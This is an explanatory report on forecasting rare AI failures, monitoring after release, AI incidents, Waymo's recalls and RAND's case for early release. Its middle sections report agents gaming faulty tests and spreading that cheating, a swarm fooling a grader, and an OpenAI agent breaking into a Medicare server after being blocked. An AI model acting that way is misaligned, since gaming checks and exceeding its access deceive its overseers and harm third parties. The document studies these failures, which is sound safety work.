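The forecast requires an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and one fixed sentence is a crude substitute for all the harmful replies a model could write. Sampling thousands of replies per prompt would be better but would take a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the compute needed.

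Testing a single reply to each request can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. The researchers gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Rare harmful answers matter even if most people ask only once, because someone who wants one can keep asking.

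To estimate these probabilities with less compute, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of each model. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to that activity as the model generates replies, which makes harmful replies more common. They weight each harmful reply x to a prompt c by p(x | c)/q(x | c), where p is its probability under the real model and q is its probability under the unsafe one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies sampled.

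Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the real model would be 10,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate is (100 × 0.0001) / 1,000, or one in 100,000. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, but each was tested on only 20 leading questions.

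Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. For the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase of that question it was 19%. A developer therefore can't learn much from a single prompt, even if they measure its risk precisely.

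Angell and colleagues therefore combined estimates for many prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% quite well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request must have had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the worst cases among new wordings of familiar requests, which is useful, but new kinds of requests would be a much harder test.

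The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial model. It relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering, whereas the most capable models now reason at length and work as agents.

### When the sample lacks the real failures

Importance sampling can reweight only the failures that the unsafe version produces. Reichherzer and colleagues found that this can make its estimates badly wrong when they studied Qwen3-8B, a small model, after further training to write secure code had made insecure code rare. Their own method reverses the training's change to the model's word probabilities and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. It then measures the failure rate at that point and how quickly the rate changes with the amount of exaggeration,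 and uses both to extrapolate back to the real model.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers found by direct sampling, which could take hundreds of thousands of runs. They also reweighted the failures with importance sampling, which worked well when a failure could take only one form but was sometimes badly wrong on longer programs. In one task, the real model wrote insecure code about 12 times in 100,000, but none of those insecure programs appeared among the exaggerated model's failures. The two reweighted estimates were about 60 and 80 times too low, while the extrapolation was 1.3 times too high. Extrapolation was also far off in some cases, including one estimate about eight times too low.

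The researchers could identify these errors only because they had also counted the real failures. A developer who needs the method because counting failures directly is impractical would not have that check.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a similar weakness in the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues. They applied it to toxic prompts from real conversations to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

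Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time, but their prompts came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably much more alike than the prompts of real users. If the riskiest prompts belong to a kind that is missing from the test, the forecast does not account for them. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which users try to extract a password from a model, and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one.

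Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that a line through the top scores of a small sample predicts the top scores of a large one. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of about three. The idea is promising for kinds of failure that a developer already knows, since the large training samples have to include them. They tested the fine-tuned models only on new examples of the same kinds.

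### New kinds of failure and changed use

All of these methods can reach rarer cases of a behaviour the developer has defined, if future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that developers draw their tests from past conversations or a small trial release, but they accept that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for more capable models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such shifts can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

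Checking that the test prompts resemble real use is not enough to make a forecast of rare failures reliable. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme cases. Suppose a model fails once in a million conversations, and then one user in 100,000 starts asking for something new, on which it fails 10% of the time. The failure rate doubles, but a random sample of 10,000 recent conversations would have about a 90% chance of including no example of the new use.

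Forecasts may also become unreliable when they extrapolate too far. Jones and colleagues checked deployments only up to about 1,000 times larger than their tests, because simulating larger ones would have cost too much. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has shown that the trend stays linear that far.

A high forecast therefore deserves more trust than a low one. If the highest scores in a small test are climbing steeply, the developer has found a specific weakness and can investigate the prompts behind it before release. A low forecast is reassuring only about the kinds of prompt tested. It does not cover behaviours that nobody scored or, since the experiments measured single replies, harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. For both reasons, it would have missed the harm to people who formed delusions while talking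 to ChatGPT.

Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probabilities in live conversations and estimate how much longer the system can run before a serious failure becomes likely. The sample would then include new uses as people adopted them, and because it would be much larger, the forecast would not have to extrapolate as far.

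## Can monitoring find new risks before they do serious harm?

If neither tests nor forecasts cover a kind of failure, the first evidence of it will come from real use. Some developers accept this, arguing that testing can't remove every surprise and that a company can limit the damage if it notices faults quickly and can update its software everywhere at once. OpenAI, for example, took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o once it had decided to. Critics reply that speed helps only when a harm is visible, slow enough to interrupt and possible to repair. An AI agent can do something irreversible within minutes or where nobody is looking. A chatbot can also weaken people's judgement too gradually for anyone to notice a change from one day to the next.

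Both sides can be right about different failures, so it helps to work out how much harm a particular failure does before anyone stops it.

### What a delay costs

The number of failures before a problem is fixed equals the failure rate, times the number of uses per day, times the days it takes to detect, confirm and fix the problem. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses and people use it 10 million times a day. It will fail 100 times a day. If the company takes three days to detect the problem, one to confirm it and two to fix it, the system will fail 600 times, and each day saved would prevent 100 of those failures.

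The time to detection depends partly on the failure rate. Suppose one in 50 affected users complains, and the company investigates after five complaints. Five complaints will take about 250 failures, which is two and a half days at 100 failures a day or 25 days at 10 a day. The same number of people are affected before the investigation starts in both cases. A company can reduce the number affected by making it easier to complain or by investigating after fewer complaints, though it will then investigate more false alarms.

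The basic calculation also assumes a constant rate. If the fault spreads and the daily number of failures doubles each day, starting at 100, there will be 6,300 failures in six days instead of 600.

Slow harm is harder to catch early. If a chatbot's influence does damage only after 60 days of regular use, and 100,000 people start using it each day, six million people will have started by the time the first cases appear. Not all of them will be harmed, but the company can no longer prevent their exposure.

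The calculation also counts failures without weighting them by severity. Six hundred clumsy replies may be tolerable, while a single wrong drug dose may kill someone. Fast correction can prevent a failure from recurring, but that is not enough when even one occurrence is unacceptable.

### Where new risks come from

Emergent risks, which testers can't see when they examine a system alone, have at least three sources.

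Users adapt to the system. Suppose the triage tool misranks 5% of patients and nurses check half of its rankings, correcting every error they find. Errors then affect 2.5% of patients. After a year of mostly good results, the nurses check only one ranking in ten, and errors affect 4.5% of patients, although the tool hasn't changed. A short trial with attentive nurses would not show this increase. Users may also adapt in order to abuse the system. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, which users quickly taught to post abuse.

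One agent's output may also become another's input, so an error or a bad habit can pass between agents that each behaved well when tested alone.

Finally, many organisations may rely on the same model. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals use different triage tools, each of which wrongly sends home 5% of urgent patients. If the tools' mistakes are independent, an urgent patient who tries both hospitals has a one in 400 chance of being sent home twice. If both hospitals use the same tool and give it the same facts, the chance could be close to one in 20. Each hospital would still see an error rate of 5%, so somebody would have to link their records to notice the problem. One advantage of sharing a model is that the vendor can correct a known fault for every hospital at once.

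### How cheating spread among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the second source directly in 17 experiments with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once per round in tasks with several rounds.

Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat, for example by making the program return the wrong answer for that one input.

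Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file that showed its teammates' code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, the file was empty, but 33% of agents cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it and saw an empty file.

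Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures seem to come from the live teams. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too, so the gap may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat.

Experiments that set the number of accepted cheats in the file give a cleaner comparison. With GPT-5.6-luna, 44% of agents cheated when the file held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

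Cheating spread to other agents even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated themselves. In another, adding a line to tell agents that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop the spread.

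Warnings worked much better early on. After an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat in the team chat, 20% of agents went on to cheat if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the file had already labelled it as accepted.

The cheating also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a second problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Starting a fresh agent for each task may therefore be an easy precaution.

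Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and none of the code was labelled. Cheating on the first of two problems rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest.

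The networks are weaker evidence than the team experiments. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat directly, but about 21 of the 191 agents that were not planted (11%) cheated early on, so most of that cheating must have had another cause. A follow-up suggests the likely cause was seeing honest teammates fail, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while almost none did with an empty file. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the evidence of spread through networks comes from a single programming problem.

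The study has other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and GPT-5.6-luna accounted for about 80% of the agents. The study shows that cheating can spread quickly between agents that rarely cheat when working alone, but it doesn't show how often this happens in companies that use such agents.

Evidence from less controlled settings is thinner. tbreak, a technology news site, describes a DeepMind experiment in which a swarm of 100 agents solved mathematical problems and shared a library of results. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The swarm used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, so a daily review of the agents' work would have come too late. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the fake proofs or filing complaints, but they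 had no tools to stop the others.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of OpenAI agents via a message board. It cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged bad behaviour more than they caused it.

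### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the agent, and the model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI was training and evaluating it on research questions, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the site blocked the agent from getting some of the data, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the server.

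Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. The breach occurred early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office learned of it around 19 September.

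Detection took the longest, but finding one breach among billions of training and evaluation runs is difficult. The month OpenAI took to send an email after discovering it is harder to excuse, because sending an email is easy.

The agency had not noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had missed it. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing earlier runs, a review prompted by its agents' hack in July of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. The review found activity on four Australian government websites. Without the more visible Hugging Face incident, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden for much longer.

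OpenAI's first account was also wrong or incomplete. In its email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But in its public statement of 28 September, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and had written files to the server.

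Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company had learned that it is better to tell people even when it has only partial information. By then, OpenAI had added alarms that react during training when a model interacts with the internet without authorisation. The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the new measures allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This improvement supports the case for fast correction, but the evidence comes from only one incident.

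The government could repair the server, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a newer platform. But nobody can undo an intrusion or be sure of recalling every copied file. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", mainly because the portal held only aggregate statistics. The limited impact was due as much to luck as to safety, and if the agent had reached patients' records, 54 days would still have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew.

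The case also shows that monitoring has to begin before release, because an agent that was not a product affected people who were not customers.

### Waymo's recalls

Several faults in Waymo's driverless taxis lasted a long time or came back, even though these cars should be close to the best case for fast correction. The cars record what happens around them, and the company owns the fleet and can update its software, which is usually all a recall requires.

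Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, with no reported injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in May 2024. Waymo updated the software by the end of that year and filed a recall of about 1,200 cars in May 2025.

The second fault was that Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses with flashing red lights. US drivers must generally stop for these buses because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded violations with cameras on its buses, and Waymo rolled out a fix in late 2025. According to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars in November 2026 to find out if the fix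 had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

The third fault was that cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after this happened 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted its cars' freeway use while it worked on the problem and later resumed freeway driving. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after more such incidents, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide.

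On 19 November, Waymo filed two further recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered 4,488 cars, the entire fleet. The police recall followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer whose directions it had been following. Waymo had finished the update for that problem on 6 November but was still working on the fix for closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents.

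| Case | How people found the problem | How long it took | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's review of old runs | 54 days to find, 29 more to tell the government | Repair the server, but not the intrusion |
| Gates and chains | Collisions and a federal investigation | About two years from the first collisions to the full fix | Repair minor damage |
| School buses | Bus cameras and federal investigators | Still under investigation about a year after the first fix | Prevent repeats, but not reverse an injury to a child |
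| Freeway work zones | Reports of cars in closed lanes | More incidents within about five months of the June recall | Stop freeway rides at once |

In the school bus and freeway cases, the problem persisted after the first attempted fix, so the time to correction should include the time needed to find out whether a fix works. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* about the most advanced AI models, many of whose safeguards are too new to have a long record in real conditions. Fixes made after release are also more likely to be hurried. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers have to correct a system while people are using it, which usually rules out retraining the whole model.

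Waymo's most dependable safeguard was to stop using its cars where they failed. The company could do this before understanding the fault, because freeways are easy to define and the cars could still serve city streets. A chatbot company would find it much harder to block bad advice to vulnerable people without also blocking much useful advice.

### Looking for risks that nobody has named

Error-rate charts and detectors for known misconduct work only after someone has defined the failure. Several other methods can find failures that nobody has defined, and each tends to find different ones.

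In an open-ended audit, investigators examine a system without a list of faults to look for. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, then asking four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Real audits will be harder, because this fault was planted and the teams knew the model was faulty. But OpenAI's automated search of simulated replies also found calculator hacking, and the company's review after the Hugging Face hack found unreported incidents. Audits seem to work best when investigators have broad access and a reason to be suspicious.

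Clustering groups large numbers of conversations by similarity, so that people can read summaries of the groups. It can reveal a pattern that is invisible in any one conversation. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, uncovered a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. The method is good at finding new uses of a system, including harmless ones that the developer never tested. It can't show what happens outside the conversation, such as whether somebody followed the advice.

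User complaints revealed both GPT-4o's flattery and the faults in Claude that Anthropic's own evaluations had missed. But victims can't complain if they don't know what happened, and Services Australia didn't know. Somebody also has to read the messages, and OpenAI's warning about Medicare at first went unread in a public inbox.

A near-miss report describes an event that could have caused harm but did not. A 1974 plane crash showed why such reports matter. An airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The United States then set up a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report near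 misses.

Near misses are useful because there are many more of them than accidents. The 13 work-zone entries in Waymo's June recall, for example, gave engineers a reason to act before anyone was hurt. For a chatbot, a near miss might be a user who almost took a dangerous dose but checked with a pharmacist first. Nobody will learn of it unless the user or the pharmacist has somewhere to report it and no reason to fear doing so.

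Reports of either kind are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may reflect what attracted public attention more than what was likely or severe. A developer can still use such reports to decide what to measure.

In a field study, researchers watch people use the system where they work or live. A study of clinics in Thailand followed nurses using a Google tool that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. The tool had been very accurate on good images, but in its first six months it refused to grade 21% of 1,838 photographs, often because the clinics were poorly lit. Slow internet also caused delays, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a rejected image could mean a trip to another hospital. The tool's accuracy score did not measure any of these problems. Field studies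 are probably the best way to notice users adapting, but they are slow and cover few sites, so they will usually miss rare failures.

These methods also depend on what each group can see. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a developer's own teams have the fullest view of the model, while outside researchers often see only its inputs and outputs, and users see failures in everyday life that testing did not produce. A fault in how two companies' agents interact may be invisible to both companies. A relative or a doctor may be the first to notice harm from months of conversation with a chatbot, but they have no access to the logs and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

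Nobody seems to have run all of these methods on the same system to see which one finds a new risk first. The cases so far suggest that they work fairly well for faults that leave a record or annoy somebody. The evidence is much weaker for slow changes in people's judgement, which do neither, and a company that relied on correcting them quickly would be taking a large risk.

### Models that developers can't watch or recall

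To monitor an AI system and respond to new risks, the developer must be able to see the system in use and change it. A company can do both with a chatbot that runs on its own computers, where it can keep logs, suspend an account or restore an earlier version for everyone.

Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware without sending data back to the developer, so the developer may not know who is using it, for what, or how often it fails. Users can also train the model further, for example to remove its refusals, so the version that does harm may not be the one the developer tested.

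If the developer of a downloadable model finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't change the copies they already have. Suppose the fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, the model is used 10 million times a day, and 30% of that use stays on the old version after the correction. The fault will still occur about 30 times a day for as long as that use continues. Deleting the original file prevents some new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies, which people can share with others.

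Publishing a model's weights helps outside researchers find faults by letting them examine its internals, as the most successful teams in Anthropic's audit did. It also lets a hospital run the model without sending patients' records to a vendor. Cloud companies and hospitals can monitor and update the copies they control, but they cannot correct anyone else's, and somebody who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to install a correction. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to find any failure it could not tolerate.

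## Should a system be released while its risks are uncertain?

No amount of testing removes every doubt about a system, so a developer who waits for certainty will never release anything. Waiting can also harm people. If a driverless car is safer than the drivers it would replace, some people will die during the delay in crashes it would have avoided. The developer also learns less about how the car performs in ordinary traffic.

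Releasing a system while its risks are uncertain exposes people who never agreed to the risk. A driverless taxi, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as the passengers who chose to ride in it. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at UC Berkeley, says in the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) that California is "taking on a lot of that trial and error". But pedestrians don't consent to the risk from human drivers either, so their lack of consent is a less clear reason to wait than it first seems.

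### RAND's case against waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares rules for when consumers may use driverless cars. The most permissive allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the stricter ones require them to be 75% or 90% safer.

Like RAND's other work on robust decisions, the study tested each rule in many possible futures (500 in this case) instead of forecasting one. Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes what a user can vary: how much people would drive without driverless cars, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly and widely driverless cars spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can be upgraded.

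RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In the near term, the earlier release saved more lives in most of the modeled futures. In the long term it saved more in all of them, often by more than half a million. In one future, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

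Very little of this advantage comes from the first cars. Early release helps mainly by bringing forward the later years, when the cars are safer and drive more of the miles. The lives saved in a year are roughly the number of road deaths, times the share of miles that driverless cars drive, times the improvement in safety. With 40,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles save 400 lives, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800.

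### What could reverse the result

All 500 futures start with cars that are already safer than human drivers. If the cars also improve with use, early release is very unlikely to do worse than waiting over several decades, so the unanimous result is less impressive than it sounds. According to its documentation, the model does not predict how fast the cars will improve or spread, and users supply those assumptions.

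Regulators would also have to know when a car was 10% safer. RAND had estimated a year earlier that demonstrating even a 20% lower death rate would take about 11 billion miles of driving. Kalra conceded that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety before it was widely used. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a sceptical blog post, adds that people would have to believe whoever identified the break-even point.

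Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do about as well as early release if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. It now looks more plausible. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a study in which Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Waymo operated in a few cities with good weather, which is easier than selling a car that can drive anywhere, but it needed only a tiny fleet. A strict rule may therefore cause fewer extra deaths than RAND estimated.

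The report's largest concession concerns public backlash. Kalra said that the reaction to one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all, and that the best rule probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The full report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), also suggests that a "middle ground" may save the most lives. The worry about backlash was justified, since two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

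The same arithmetic shows roughly how much a backlash would matter. Releasing the cars a year earlier adds one more year at the high rate by 2070, which saves 28,800 lives. A backlash that set the whole industry back five years would prevent the cars from saving five times as many. On these numbers, the earlier release is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a backlash by less than 20 percentage points.

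RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. RAND said neither the spouse nor these companies had influenced the report. It published the model, so readers can check the reasoning.

### Waymo's record

Waymo cites the RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfect cars. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

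| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and its mileage comes from the company. The human crash rates come from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

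People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Differences in the human rate between cities affect the comparison more. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but it is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco.

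The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result using a different method. Teoh and colleagues read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, which had only two crashes.

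Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries between driverless and human-driven cars. Jang studied crashes from all US driverless operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. The driverless figure was 44% when someone was on board, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This finding covers only the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo's airbag deployment rate is also 82% lower than that of human drivers, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars can't explain most of the overall advantage.

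The record doesn't yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and Waymo says it has too few miles to tell. At the US average death rate used in RAND's mileage calculations, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars. None appeared to be Waymo's fault, and one happened after the period in the table. With counts this small, the true rate for Waymo's cars could be well above or below the human one.

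The same problem affects a dispute over professional drivers. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* criticises a report by a transit advocacy group and a transportation research programme, which said that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles, while the New York fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion. Waymo's rate is higher, but the margins of error overlap, so the figures don't support the report's claim or show that Waymo is safer by this measure. There are far more cases of injury crashes of any severity, and Waymo's rate for those was about a third of the New York fleet's.

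The comparison also leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that other drivers caused most of them. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But in October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's analysis would leave this crash out, both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. The comparison is fair because police statistics also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being hit, but it misses a kind of harm that a cautious car may cause quite often.

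### Whether a better average is enough

Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing total deaths is only the first requirement. He imagines driverless cars cutting US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child hit in a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept this, despite the lives saved. Koopman therefore wants driverless cars to meet several minimum standards. They should be no more dangerous than human drivers overall, shift no substantial risk onto any group, obey the rules of the road and avoid crashes that a competent driver would avoid.

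So far, Waymo's figures show no shift of risk onto people outside the car. The company reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. Its cars have been less good at following the rules of the road, as its recalls involving stopped school buses and closed lanes showed. Under Koopman's standards, a good average safety record could not excuse those faults, but a company that met every standard could release its system before it was perfect.

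Critics also point out that safer cars may lead to more driving. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall between 2023 and 2025. That is weak evidence about Waymo, whose cars drove only about 0.1% of the miles in the San Francisco area in 2024. The worry is still reasonable, since cheap robotaxis could draw people away from buses and trains. On Waymo's figures, each million miles its cars take over from human drivers prevents 3.1 injury crashes, and each million miles of additional driving adds 0.67. The cars would have to drive more than four and a half additional miles for every mile they took over before injury crashes increased. That seems unlikely, although this calculation leaves out the effects of added congestion.

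### When the argument carries over to general-purpose AI

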